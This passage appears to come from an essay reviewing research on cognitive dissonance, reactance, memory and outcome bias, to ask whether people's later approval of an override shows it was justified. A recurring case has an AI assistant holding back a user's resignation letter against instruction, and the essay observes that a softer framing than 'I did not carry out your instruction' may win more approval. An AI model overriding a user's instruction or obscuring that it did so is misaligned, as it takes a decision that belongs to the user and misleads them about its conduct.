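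The corrected effect is smaller than psychologists used to think. Izuma and Murayama combined four of the early corrected studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), where *d* is the difference between conditions in standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of studies that predated the criticism, had put the effect at 0.61.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) used much more evidence, covering 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained it. If scores in two groups follow normal curves, an effect of that size means that a random person from the higher group will outscore a random person from the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no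 effect.

The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered online experiment on incentivized decisions under risk, which found no support for the effect. People may find it harder to talk themselves into liking a gamble than a poster, because a gamble's odds and payoffs are stated in numbers.

Post-decisional rationalization occurs for at least some choices, but the effect in these studies is modest. It could tip the opinion of someone nearly indifferent about staying in a job, but it would not by itself explain how someone desperate to leave becomes grateful for having stayed. However, dissonance theory predicts a larger effect for more important decisions, and how people rate a poster is a poor guide to how they feel about a career or a month in hospital.

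In one respect, Chen and Risen's criticism also favours the thank-you theory. The 2 a.m. instruction was a noisy measure of what the user wanted, and deleting the letter at eight revealed more about it. If the user seems much fonder of the job by Friday, that may be partly because they had wanted to keep it all along. The change in what they say would then overstate how far their opinion moved, and their approval would reflect a preference that existed before the override.

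The same problem could arise if a hospital surveyed only the committed patients who later chose to continue treatment voluntarily, and found that they became more favourable after making that choice. They may have been more favourable than the other patients from the start, and their early complaints may have measured their views poorly. The hospital couldn't conclude that choosing to stay had changed their minds, or that patients who left would have become more favourable if it had kept them longer.

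### Writing an essay one disagrees with

Dissonance theory also predicts that people paid to say something they don't believe will come to believe it more if they are paid less. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those paid $20 did. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who lied for $1 could reduce the conflict by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

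Researchers later varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. In these induced-compliance experiments, participants typically write an essay arguing for something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write it. People who feel free have no one else to hold responsible for the essay, so their opinions should move further towards it. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper tested this with essays supporting a campus alcohol ban. They found a very large effect, 2.40 standard deviations, in a study of thirty participants, ten in each condition.

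Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a modified version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the essays argued for higher tuition fees. Some students wrote them after a reminder that they could refuse, and others were told to write them. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university should look into. The laboratories recruited 4,898 students and, after exclusions, included 3,822 in the main comparison of opinions after the essay.

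Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to students' support for the fee increase. On a nine-point scale, students who had been free to refuse averaged 2.60 and those instructed to write averaged 2.66 (*d* = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for the increase made people somewhat more favourable to it (*d* = 0.26). Most laboratories had also asked students' opinions at least a week earlier. In those laboratories, support had since risen by 1.00 point among students who were free to refuse, 0.97 among those instructed to write and 0.47 among those who wrote about something else.

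Defenders of the theory replied that the instructed students may still have felt they had a choice. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9 on average, close to the midpoint, compared with 6.50 for those who got the reminder. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that even this moderate sense of freedom might have produced dissonance in both groups. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using the freedom students reported instead of their assigned condition. Among those who had argued for the unpopular policy, only students who reported high freedom moved towards it.

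Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied on behalf of the replication team that nine earlier studies had recorded even higher feelings of freedom in their low-choice groups, and that their authors had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. The reanalysis is also correlational. A student strongly opposed to higher fees may both feel less free while defending them and be harder to persuade, whether or not dissonance is involved.

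Critics also suggested that the pandemic, the length of the essay or a filler task before it might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a brief filler task can remove the effect, it would rarely appear in ordinary life, where people are nearly always doing something beforehand.

The earlier evidence is weaker than its volume suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that used essays of this kind, with an average of fewer than 17 participants per condition. A simple comparison needs about 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. The argument continued in 2025, when Harmon-Jones and colleagues published recommendations for such experiments under the title "Valid replications require valid methods". An identically titled piece from Replication Index asked whether the same standard applied to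 the original studies.

Modern students, who sign consent forms stressing that they can leave at any time, may no longer feel compelled by an experimenter's instruction. But anyone whose theory depends on this needs to specify in advance how little freedom counts as low. For now, the replication gives no good reason to think that feeling free to refuse makes people more likely to rationalize what they did. It does suggest that arguing for something can make people like it slightly more, even when someone else assigned the task. A ward might therefore get a more favourable answer about whether patients' admission was right if it first asks them to list the ways in which hospital helped them.

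### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known story about dissonance comes from outside the laboratory. In 1954, Dorothy Martin predicted an apocalyptic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. In the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that the group then believed more firmly than ever and began recruiting. They argued that the believers couldn't bear to have been wrong and that winning converts would make them feel right.

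Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from newly opened archives that nearly the opposite happened: Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly also used periodicals from the time and looked into the members' later lives.

The researchers also took part in the events they were studying. Bunk, a history website, reports that the University of Michigan's collection of Festinger's papers became available in early 2025, and that Kelly found evidence in it of manipulation by the researchers and their hired observers. Riecken quickly gained high standing in the group, whose members called him "Brother Henry". Even an accurate account of the events could not have shown how believers behave when nobody interferes with them.

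The corrected free-choice experiments never depended on this story, so losing it doesn't affect them. But it was the most vivid reason for thinking that people will defend a costly commitment against almost any evidence. Without it, it is harder to dismiss a former patient's approval just by saying that people always justify what they have been through.

### Inflated or informative?

Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that researchers have commonly viewed the spreading of alternatives as a way of reducing dissonance. Other explanations exist, and they differ in what they imply about later approval.

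If dissonance is responsible, the approval is inflated, because taking either option would have made the person feel better about it. Suppose the user would have rated staying in their job and leaving it at 6 each before deciding, and that either decision adds half a point to the chosen option and takes half a point from the rejected one. The user would then prefer whichever option they took by a full point, and so would approve of either decision.

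Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, explains the effect without relying on discomfort. It holds that people often infer their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. A woman who notices that she always takes the window seat may conclude that she likes the view. But taking the seat is evidence of her taste only if she chose it freely from several, so she may misjudge her taste if she forgets that it was the last one on the plane.

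After an override, self-perception can give people good or bad grounds for concluding what they wanted. A user who remembers deleting the letter in the morning has some reason to conclude that they wanted to stay. A patient who remembers taking every tablet may conclude that they wanted treatment, even though they took the tablets because nurses were watching.

People may also learn what they like by choosing. Someone deciding between two apartments has to picture the walk to work and the street noise, and may discover that quiet matters more to them than they had realized. Their second rating then differs from the first because they know more. Some brain-imaging research suggests that preferences change during the decision rather than after it, which would fit this explanation. However, Izuma and Murayama warn that most such studies used the uncorrected experiment.

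Learning of this kind would make later approval informative. When the user reread the letter at eight, they may have thought about the rent, their colleagues and what had gone wrong the day before. If so, their preference for staying is based on a better understanding of the alternatives than they had at 2 a.m. But that preference is about the job, so it is better evidence that they are glad about the outcome than that they endorse what the assistant did.

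The essay replication also raises the possibility that people persuade themselves by thinking of arguments. Whether this makes their approval more reliable depends on the arguments and on whether they considered both sides. The students were told to argue only for the fee increase, so their change in attitude isn't evidence that the increase was a good idea. Someone who weighs the arguments for and against an override might change their attitude just as much, but with better reason.

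The replication doesn't settle whether dissonance or self-perception changed the students' opinions. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote about something else, which self-perception doesn't predict. But among students who were free to refuse, those who reported the most discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy, and discomfort did not account for the shift in opinion. Those results are hard to explain by dissonance too, unless some students had already relieved their discomfort by changing their minds before they were asked about their feelings.

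In free-choice designs where people chose between strings of nonsense letters, they could not have learned anything about the destinations by choosing, so any rise in their ratings must be inflation, whether from dissonance or from a mistaken inference about their own taste. An experiment that only varies whether people choose before or after the second rating can't separate inflation from learning, because deliberating between two prints can produce both. The pooled effect of 0.40 therefore isn't enough to determine how far to discount someone's approval. We would need to know how much of their opinion came from thinking about the options and how much from simply having picked one.

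## Do people also come to accept what others imposed on them?

An override takes a choice away, so we can't assume that it affects people the way choosing a poster does. Someone who has accepted one of two jobs has that choice to defend, but a patient whom doctors commit to hospital against her will has only her refusal to defend. If she wants her opinions to fit her conduct, she has a reason to keep thinking she was right to refuse.

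Results from the dissonance experiments are mixed. In Sharot's vacation study, people's ratings didn't rise when a computer chose for them. But in the essay replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students who were told to write in favor of a fee increase moved as far towards supporting it as students who were free to refuse. Those students composed the arguments themselves, though, whereas the user in the resignation case was asleep while the assistant held the letter.

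### Memory for assigned options

In 2003 the psychologists Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson compared how people remember options they chose and options they were assigned. They gave 114 students descriptions of pairs of houses, roommates and cars, with five good and five bad features for each option. Some students chose from each pair. The experimenters told the others which option was theirs and asked how much they expected to like it. About 45 minutes later, the students saw a list of features and had to say which option each feature belonged to, or whether it was new.

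Students who chose their option tended to remember in its favour. On a scale where zero means no bias, they averaged 0.10, while students with assigned options averaged −0.07. The second figure is too close to zero to show that memory is biased against assigned options, but the two groups clearly differed. Students with assigned options attributed more of the bad features to their own option (27%) than to the alternative (22%). The comparison leaves out 20 students who forgot which options were theirs, 18 of them from the assignment group, so those who remained may have paid more attention than usual to what they got.

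Mather and her colleagues explain the difference by what people reasonably expect. Someone who remembers picking the brick house assumes it must have been the better one and fills gaps in memory to match. People have no reason to assume this about a house they were given at random. The same pattern held when the options were restaurants and the students could win a real meal.

Someone who overrides a choice, though, normally claims to be acting for the other person's good, not choosing at random. Benney and Henkel (2006) tested the effect of such a claim in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*. They told some participants that chance had determined their options and others that a computer had used their personality profile to select the options in their best interest. The best-interest group remembered their options as favourably as people who had chosen freely, but those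 who believed that chance had decided did not.

If the same is true of human decision-makers, "I did this for your own good" may lead someone to remember an imposed option more favorably, provided they believe it. None of these participants had asked for the other option and been refused, and an involuntarily committed patient may well think the doctor was protecting the hospital. But if trust in the decision-maker has this effect, a trusted doctor will get more approval than a distrusted one for an equally bad decision.

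### Reactance

In 1966 Jack Brehm, who devised the free-choice experiment, proposed that people resist losing a freedom. Psychologists call the motive to recover that freedom reactance. One sign of reactance is that the forbidden option becomes more attractive. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which participants rated a record much more highly after learning that they couldn't have it as a gift and would have to choose another. This is the opposite of the fox's response to the grapes. A user who discovers that the assistant held back a resignation letter might want to resign even more.

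If people usually reacted like this, we could take later approval more seriously, because it would have had to overcome resentment. But a large body of research on rationalization suggests that people make the best of whatever they are stuck with. Laurin and colleagues thought both reactions could occur. Participants who couldn't have the record as a gift could still buy it in a shop, whereas studies of rationalization mostly concern things that have already happened or certainly will. Perhaps people resist a restriction while it might still fail and accept it once it is certain.

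To test this, they told 76 undergraduates that experts had concluded that lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read only this. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students facing the certain law were more favourable to lower limits (a standardized difference of 0.26, *p* = 0.04), and students facing the probable law were less favourable (−0.18, *p* = 0.06). The differences came from students who drove often (0.41 and −0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction.

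Students may instead have taken the law's certainty as a sign that it was sensible, since a law that is certain to pass sounds as if nobody objects to it. To address this, the second experiment had 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban would apply to them, they attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel if the ban was certain, and more if it was only likely. People who read about India showed neither effect, though they got the same hints about how sensible the ban was.

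This rules out the duller explanation fairly well, but the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and several results only just reached statistical significance. Participants also answered right after reading about a law, before living under it. The second experiment measured how much people valued the freedom they were losing, but someone can decide that phoning from the car doesn't matter much and still think the government has no right to ban it.

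Attention affects the response as well as certainty. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) report that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy with another task. An assistant that mentions that "the letter is in your drafts" might therefore get a warmer response than one that writes, more candidly, "I did not carry out your instruction", even if both did the same thing overnight.

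### The days after a change takes effect

Laurin later looked for rationalization outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she reports three field studies of whether people become more favourable to a change once it takes effect. All three compared answers from just before a known date with answers from just after it.

The first study concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 residents answered the day before the ban and 50 the following week, and that the later group was more positive about it. The two groups were different people, recruited through Facebook, so the second may have included more supporters.

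The second study was better designed. Smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, including parks and restaurant patios, where the province was about to ban it. They gave a second estimate later, 127 of them two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), those who answered before the ban gave much the same estimates as the first time, while those who answered after it said they had done less of their smoking in the prohibited places. Laurin thinks they were playing down how much the ban would affect them. They may also have been reluctant to admit to something that had just become illegal.

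In her third, preregistered study, Laurin asked 621 Americans what they thought of Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after the inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate, people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony, and people who said they had learned nothing new. The shift seemed to depend on how real the presidency now felt to them.

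This is useful evidence because the new president had had almost no time to benefit anyone, so any improvement in opinion must have had another cause. That cause may not have been rationalization, though. Every participant lived through the same inauguration, so there was no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed over an ordinary week of news. People who lose an election have also usually accepted the voting procedure, unlike a patient who never agreed to let a doctor decide.

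Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy begins will overestimate the opposition it will meet. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* applied this conclusion to New York's plan to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan. It predicted that motorists would come to view the fee at least slightly more favorably "regardless of how it impacts their commute in practice".

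Stockholm had already tried such a charge, from January to July 2006, and the results show how hard that prediction is to test. Most residents opposed the trial beforehand. Traffic into the centre fell sharply, and in a referendum that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Support kept growing after it became permanent the next year. Polls would show the same rise whether residents had discovered that they liked shorter queues and quieter streets or had got used to paying.

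Two details suggest that the benefits mattered. First, the trial was temporary and a vote was coming, so the hypothesis from the speed-limit experiment predicts reactance, yet opinion moved in favor of the charge. Second, voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums mostly rejected the charge, which was just as real for their commuters, who paid it without getting quieter streets at home. These voters may also have disliked it more to begin with, so the contrast isn't decisive. To tell adjustment from benefit, researchers need people who had the restriction without the benefit, as in this comparison, or a measure of the benefit that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the restriction.

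### Outcomes that nobody can reverse

A restriction can be certain but temporary, like a month-long hospital order. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied permanence separately. They ran a photography course at Harvard in which each student made two prints that meant something to them and gave one up. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, while for the others the decision was final.

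About three days later, students' preference for the print they kept over the one they gave up had grown more among those who couldn't swap than among those who could (*r* = 0.45, *p* = 0.03). Only one student asked to swap. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to their feelings. More than a week after the darkroom session, when no one could swap any longer, a gap remained but fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

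The analysis covered just 25 of the students who reported their actual feelings, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.72. Students also knew the rule before they chose, so those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. The next experiment removed that possibility. Participants ranked nine art posters, and the experimenter offered them a choice between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. She told them whether they could exchange their poster within the month only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, people with a final choice had moved their poster up by an average of 0.7 places, while people who could exchange it showed no such rise (*r* = 0.37, *p* = 0.05, with 29 participants).

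Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiment doesn't undermine this comparison. Everyone chose first and was then randomly assigned to be able to reverse the choice or not. The choices therefore reflected people's existing tastes equally in both groups, and the difference between the groups seems to have come from whether the choice was final.

*Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three further studies of how this happens. After a final decision, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one come to mind more easily. While the decision can still be changed, the reverse tends to be true. In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, one of the researchers recalls a skiing holiday when skis that couldn't be returned to the shop seemed perfect, while boots that could be returned felt slightly too small all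 week.

The people in these experiments all chose for themselves, so the results show an effect of finality, not of imposition. But the mechanism may not require a choice, since someone who can no longer change an outcome has little reason to dwell on its faults, whoever brought it about. The participants also failed to foresee the effect, so a person who says "I would never forgive you" about an irreversible override may be sincere but wrong. Someone who knows this research could predict forgiveness more confidently than that person could, but the prediction would not help justify the override.

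### Women denied an abortion

The stakes in the Turnaway Study were closer to those of a real override. American researchers recruited women at 30 abortion facilities between 2008 and 2010, including women whom the clinics turned away, mostly because their pregnancies were past the clinic's limit. They surveyed 161 of the women turned away, first a week after the refusal and then every six months for five years. Among other things, they asked whether the women still wished they could have had the abortion.

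| Time of interview | Still wished they could have had the abortion |
|---|---|
| One week after the refusal | 65% |
| After the birth | 12% |
| Around the child's first birthday | 7% |
| Five years | 4% |

Secular Pro-Life, an American group that opposes abortion, quotes these figures from the researchers' book. The percentages include women who were unsure. Snyder (2024), also writing from the anti-abortion side, notes in *The Turnaway Study's Overlooked Findings* that 59% answered "yes" and 6% "don't know" at one week, compared with 11% "yes" and 1% "don't know" after the birth.

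Snyder writes that, after five years, 96% of the women who gave birth no longer wished they had aborted. The number follows from the table, but "no longer" suggests that they had all wished it before, and about a third had already answered "no" a week after the clinic refused them. Some of these women may have been ambivalent all along or relieved that the question was closed, and others may have begun adjusting within days. We can't tell these groups apart from the figures. Some women also left the study, and those who stayed may have been doing better than those who left.

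Even with these qualifications, the change is large, and most of it came between the first interview and the one after the birth. Harman's explanation fits that timing. A woman who wishes before the birth that she had had the abortion is wishing for a different course of events, but after it she would be wishing away a particular child, whom she probably loves. Her answer can therefore change completely without any change in her view of whether the clinic should have helped her, which the question didn't cover.

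Being better off doesn't easily explain the women's change either. The same project found that being denied an abortion harmed women's finances and physical health and their children's wellbeing, though it found no lasting harm to the women's mental health. A woman might reasonably think her child worth all of that. But nearly everyone in a group can come to accept an imposed outcome even when it left them worse off on average by several ordinary measures.

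The researchers also followed women who did get their abortions, and the great majority continued to say it had been the right decision. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing two-way approval in a decision of this importance. The comparison is imperfect because the women weren't randomly assigned, and because asking one group whether the abortion was the right decision is different from asking the other whether they still wished they could have had one. But many of the women in the two groups differed mainly in whether they were a little before or a little after a clinic's cutoff, and few in either group came to wish for the other outcome.

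Refusing women an abortion usually isn't paternalistic, since the people who set such limits are mostly trying to protect the fetus. If anything, that makes the result more striking, because most of the women came to accept the outcome even though, unlike the best-interest group in Benney and Henkel's experiment, they had little reason to think it reflected a careful choice in their interest.

### When doctors decide to end life support

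In the cases so far, having less control either made people resentful or pushed them towards acceptance, but it can also be a relief. For *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed parents in the United States and France whose newborn babies had died after life support was withdrawn. The decision generally fell to the parents in the United States and to doctors in France. The researchers also ran three laboratory studies in which people imagined facing such a decision.

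People who felt personally responsible for the decision had more negative feelings than people for whom someone else had made the same decision. Deciding also made it harder for participants to cope, which weakened their wish to decide, yet they resented giving up the option to choose.

The interviews alone couldn't establish that responsibility caused the extra distress. French and American parents differ in what they expect of doctors and in the support hospitals give them, and parents who expect a doctor to decide may not feel deprived of the choice when one does. The laboratory studies could hold the outcome fixed and vary who chose it, but imagining the death of a child is a poor substitute for living through it. The two methods agree, which makes the finding more credible than either would alone.

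The outcome in this case was the same whoever decided, which matters for the thank-you theory. If parents felt better when a doctor had decided, it was because the doctor had taken on the guilt, not because the doctor had chosen more wisely. A parent might be grateful for that for the rest of their life, and the gratitude would be a real benefit of having someone else decide. But the parent would have been grateful whether the doctor ended life support or continued it, so the gratitude can't help us judge which was right.

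The parents in the French arrangement may not have objected at all. If a mother begs the doctors to continue treatment and they stop, she has no decision of her own to feel guilty about, but her resentment at being overruled about her child's life may outweigh any relief. Neither the interviews nor the experiments were designed to test cases like hers, where someone's choice is overridden.

### Features of an override that attract approval

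Suppose two equally ill patients are admitted to the same ward on the same day under the same kind of order. One has a tribunal hearing next week that might release her, and the other has just lost his final appeal. If Laurin and colleagues are right that people resent a restriction more when it might be lifted, she will be more hostile to her admission than he is to his. An interviewer who didn't know about the hearings might conclude that the doctors had judged his case better. If the tribunal turns her down, her opinion may soon soften, even though the decision did not make her admission any more necessary.

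People should also find an irreversible override easier to approve of later, because it gives them more reason to look for its good points and fewer chances to dwell on the alternative. But we normally ask for a stronger justification before doing something to a person that nobody can undo. On this evidence, the overrides that most need justifying may also be the ones that people most easily come to approve of. The held letter is a safer case, because the user could still have sent it at eight o'clock, so nothing had yet forced them to make peace with staying. If an assistant had instead sent a resignation that the user wanted to keep as a draft, and the manager had accepted it, the user would have had much more to reconcile themselves to.

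The effect of who decided is less consistent. People seem to give an imposed option extra credit when they think someone chose it in their interest, but not when they think they got it by chance. When every option is terrible, they may be glad that somebody else took responsibility. An override can lose this advantage if the person had firmly refused, or if the way it is done keeps reminding them they had no say.

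These tendencies have limits. Laurin and colleagues suggest that some restrictions are too sudden or too abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. Although Dax Cowart's treatment was over and irreversible, he objected to it for the rest of his life.

The psychological effects are also strongest where we have the least evidence about overrides. The experiments that isolate certainty and finality used speed limits and posters, while the studies of serious decisions can't fully separate adjustment from love, relief or real benefit. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the bias from finality, but much less confident about its size in a hospital. Even so, a hospital that cared only about its approval ratings would have some reason to shorten appeals, present every order as settled and describe it as chosen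 specially for the patient, even if this didn't improve its decisions about whom to commit.

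## How does memory change the verdict on an override?

Anyone who judges an override months later has to rely on memory, even if they feel no need to make peace with what happened. A patient looking back on four weeks in hospital remembers some moments much better than others, and she can't add up all the bad hours. She also knows by then how things turned out.

### A longer trial that people preferred

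Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of them (69%) chose the long one, even though the short one would have meant less pain in total.

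The students' choices depended on how the long trial ended. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. Most students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it included all the cold of the short one plus more. About half knew it had lasted longer, but this made little difference to what they chose, and one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

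Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People tend to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and to neglect its length. This tendency conflicts with the principle that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, a principle Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compare to a law of logic. The simplest way to follow this principle is to add up the discomfort over time.

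Suppose a hospital holds two patients against their will, and each rates his discomfort every day from 0 to 10. One goes home after two days, both rated 8. The other has the same two days, then a milder third day that does nothing for his health.

| | Discomfort each day | Peak-end score | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Long stay | 8, 8, 4 | 6 | 6.7 | 20 |

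Suppose a hospital overrides the choices of two patients. The first has two days of suffering, each rated 8, and the second has the same two days plus a third rated 4. The extra day raises the total from 16 to 20 but lowers the peak-end score, which is the average of the worst day and the last day, from 8 to 6. If the patients are otherwise alike, the second is more likely to thank the hospital, although it treated him worse.

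Other people may not correct the mistake. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read ratings of a stranger's discomfort, supposedly made every five minutes, and judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. A relative or judge who read the second patient's chart might therefore also think he had the easier stay.

### The colonoscopy trial

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested a gentler ending to a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of the 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The patients had agreed to join a study, but nobody told them which group they were in.

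Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other group, while the worst pain was almost the same (8.0 and 8.1). After the sedatives wore off, patients in the extended group rated their total discomfort at an average of 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They were also less likely to rank the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences (8.3% compared with 14.0%).

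It is less clear whether the gentler ending changed what patients did. Over a median of about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others came back for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, their reasons for having this one and what the doctors had found.

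The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will prefer more pain to less. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain during them was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7), so the two groups probably suffered about the same amount in total. We can conclude that people remember a real medical procedure as less painful, by about half a point out of ten, when it ends better.

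### Peak and end, or just the average?

The evidence partly supports the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluation of it. Length had essentially no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. An episode with a terrible low point and a bad ending has usually been bad in between, so the high correlation doesn't show that people ignore the rest.

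Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* Several times a day for four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported how happy they felt. People's average report explained 46% of the variation in how happy they later said they were in general. Adding their happiest moment and their last report raised this only to 48%. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average answer over the four weeks, those two moments added almost nothing. An interviewer might therefore get a more accurate account of a hospital stay by asking what most days were like than by asking how the stay was.

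The effect of an ending may also fade. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which peaks and ends predicted people's evaluations soon after an event, but less well somewhere between three and seven weeks later. By then people relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. The user in the resignation case thanked the assistant within days, so the ending could still have had a strong influence. The European patients gave their opinions three months after admission, and for those who had gone home early on, the last day on the ward had probably lost much of its effect.

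Even if people remember an experience by its average, their later approval is a poor guide to how much they went through, because an average ignores length too. In the table, the pointless third day lowers the average from 8 to 6.7. A patient who remembered only the average would see no difference between a week of compulsory treatment and three months of it at the same intensity, though much of what people object to in a detention is its length. There are probably exceptions. Kahneman and colleagues expect length to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated, and a patient who has counted the days to a tribunal hearing will probably remember the number.

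People also form some of their opinions during an experience and repeat them afterwards. In experiments reported in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026), participants saw sequences of seven numbers representing sums of money. Those who knew they would only have to recall the numbers remembered 61% of them. Those who might instead have to say what the sequence was worth remembered 50%, apparently because they were already valuing it as they watched. A hospital stay is very different from a row of numbers, but if patients also form judgments as they go, part of what they later tell an interviewer may be a view they formed while still psychotic or heavily sedated.

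### Knowing how things turned out

So far the question has been how unpleasant an override was. Asking whether it was right means judging a decision that somebody made without knowing what would happen next. The person judging it usually knows the outcome and finds it hard to ignore.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and told some of them how the event had supposedly ended. Those who were told an ending judged it more likely than those who weren't, even when it was false. They also overestimated how much they would have known without being told.

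Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, and warning people about it has little effect.

A patient who recovers in hospital may come to think her recovery was predictable, and give her doctors too much credit for a gamble. Hindsight bias can also count against an override that worked. If doctors commit a suicidal woman to hospital and she survives, she may conclude from her survival that she was never really in danger and that the doctors overreacted.

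Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to evaluate a series of decisions, including a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students thought better of the decision when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the patient had died. Everyone saw the 8% figure, so nobody had to guess how risky the operation had looked. When asked, students agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgments. With gambles for money, they also thought better of a choice if the rejected option turned out badly.

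*Reply to IRSP decision letter*, a replication team's response to a journal editor, criticizes the original study's small samples but adds that many later studies have found outcome bias in other contexts.

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. A patient who never saw her medical notes can reasonably treat her recovery as some evidence that the doctors knew what they were doing. Once she has read the notes and learned what the doctors knew, her recovery should affect her opinion of the decision much less.

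Outcome bias is one way gladness can turn into endorsement. In Howard's example of the father who quadrupled his child's college fund on slot machines, the child may be inclined to forgive the gamble. If he had lost the money, the same child would probably call the gamble outrageous, though the risk was exactly the same. Similarly, if the manager announces promotions on Friday, the user may decide that the assistant showed excellent judgment in holding the letter, even though it knew nothing about the promotions.

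### Forgetting the refusal

People can also misremember what they used to think. In a 1973 study, George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high-school students about busing pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with one another into small discussion groups, along with another student they had secretly prepared to argue the opposite side. Many participants changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered their answers well. Those who had been persuaded tended to remember their original opinion as close to their new one, whichever side they had started on.

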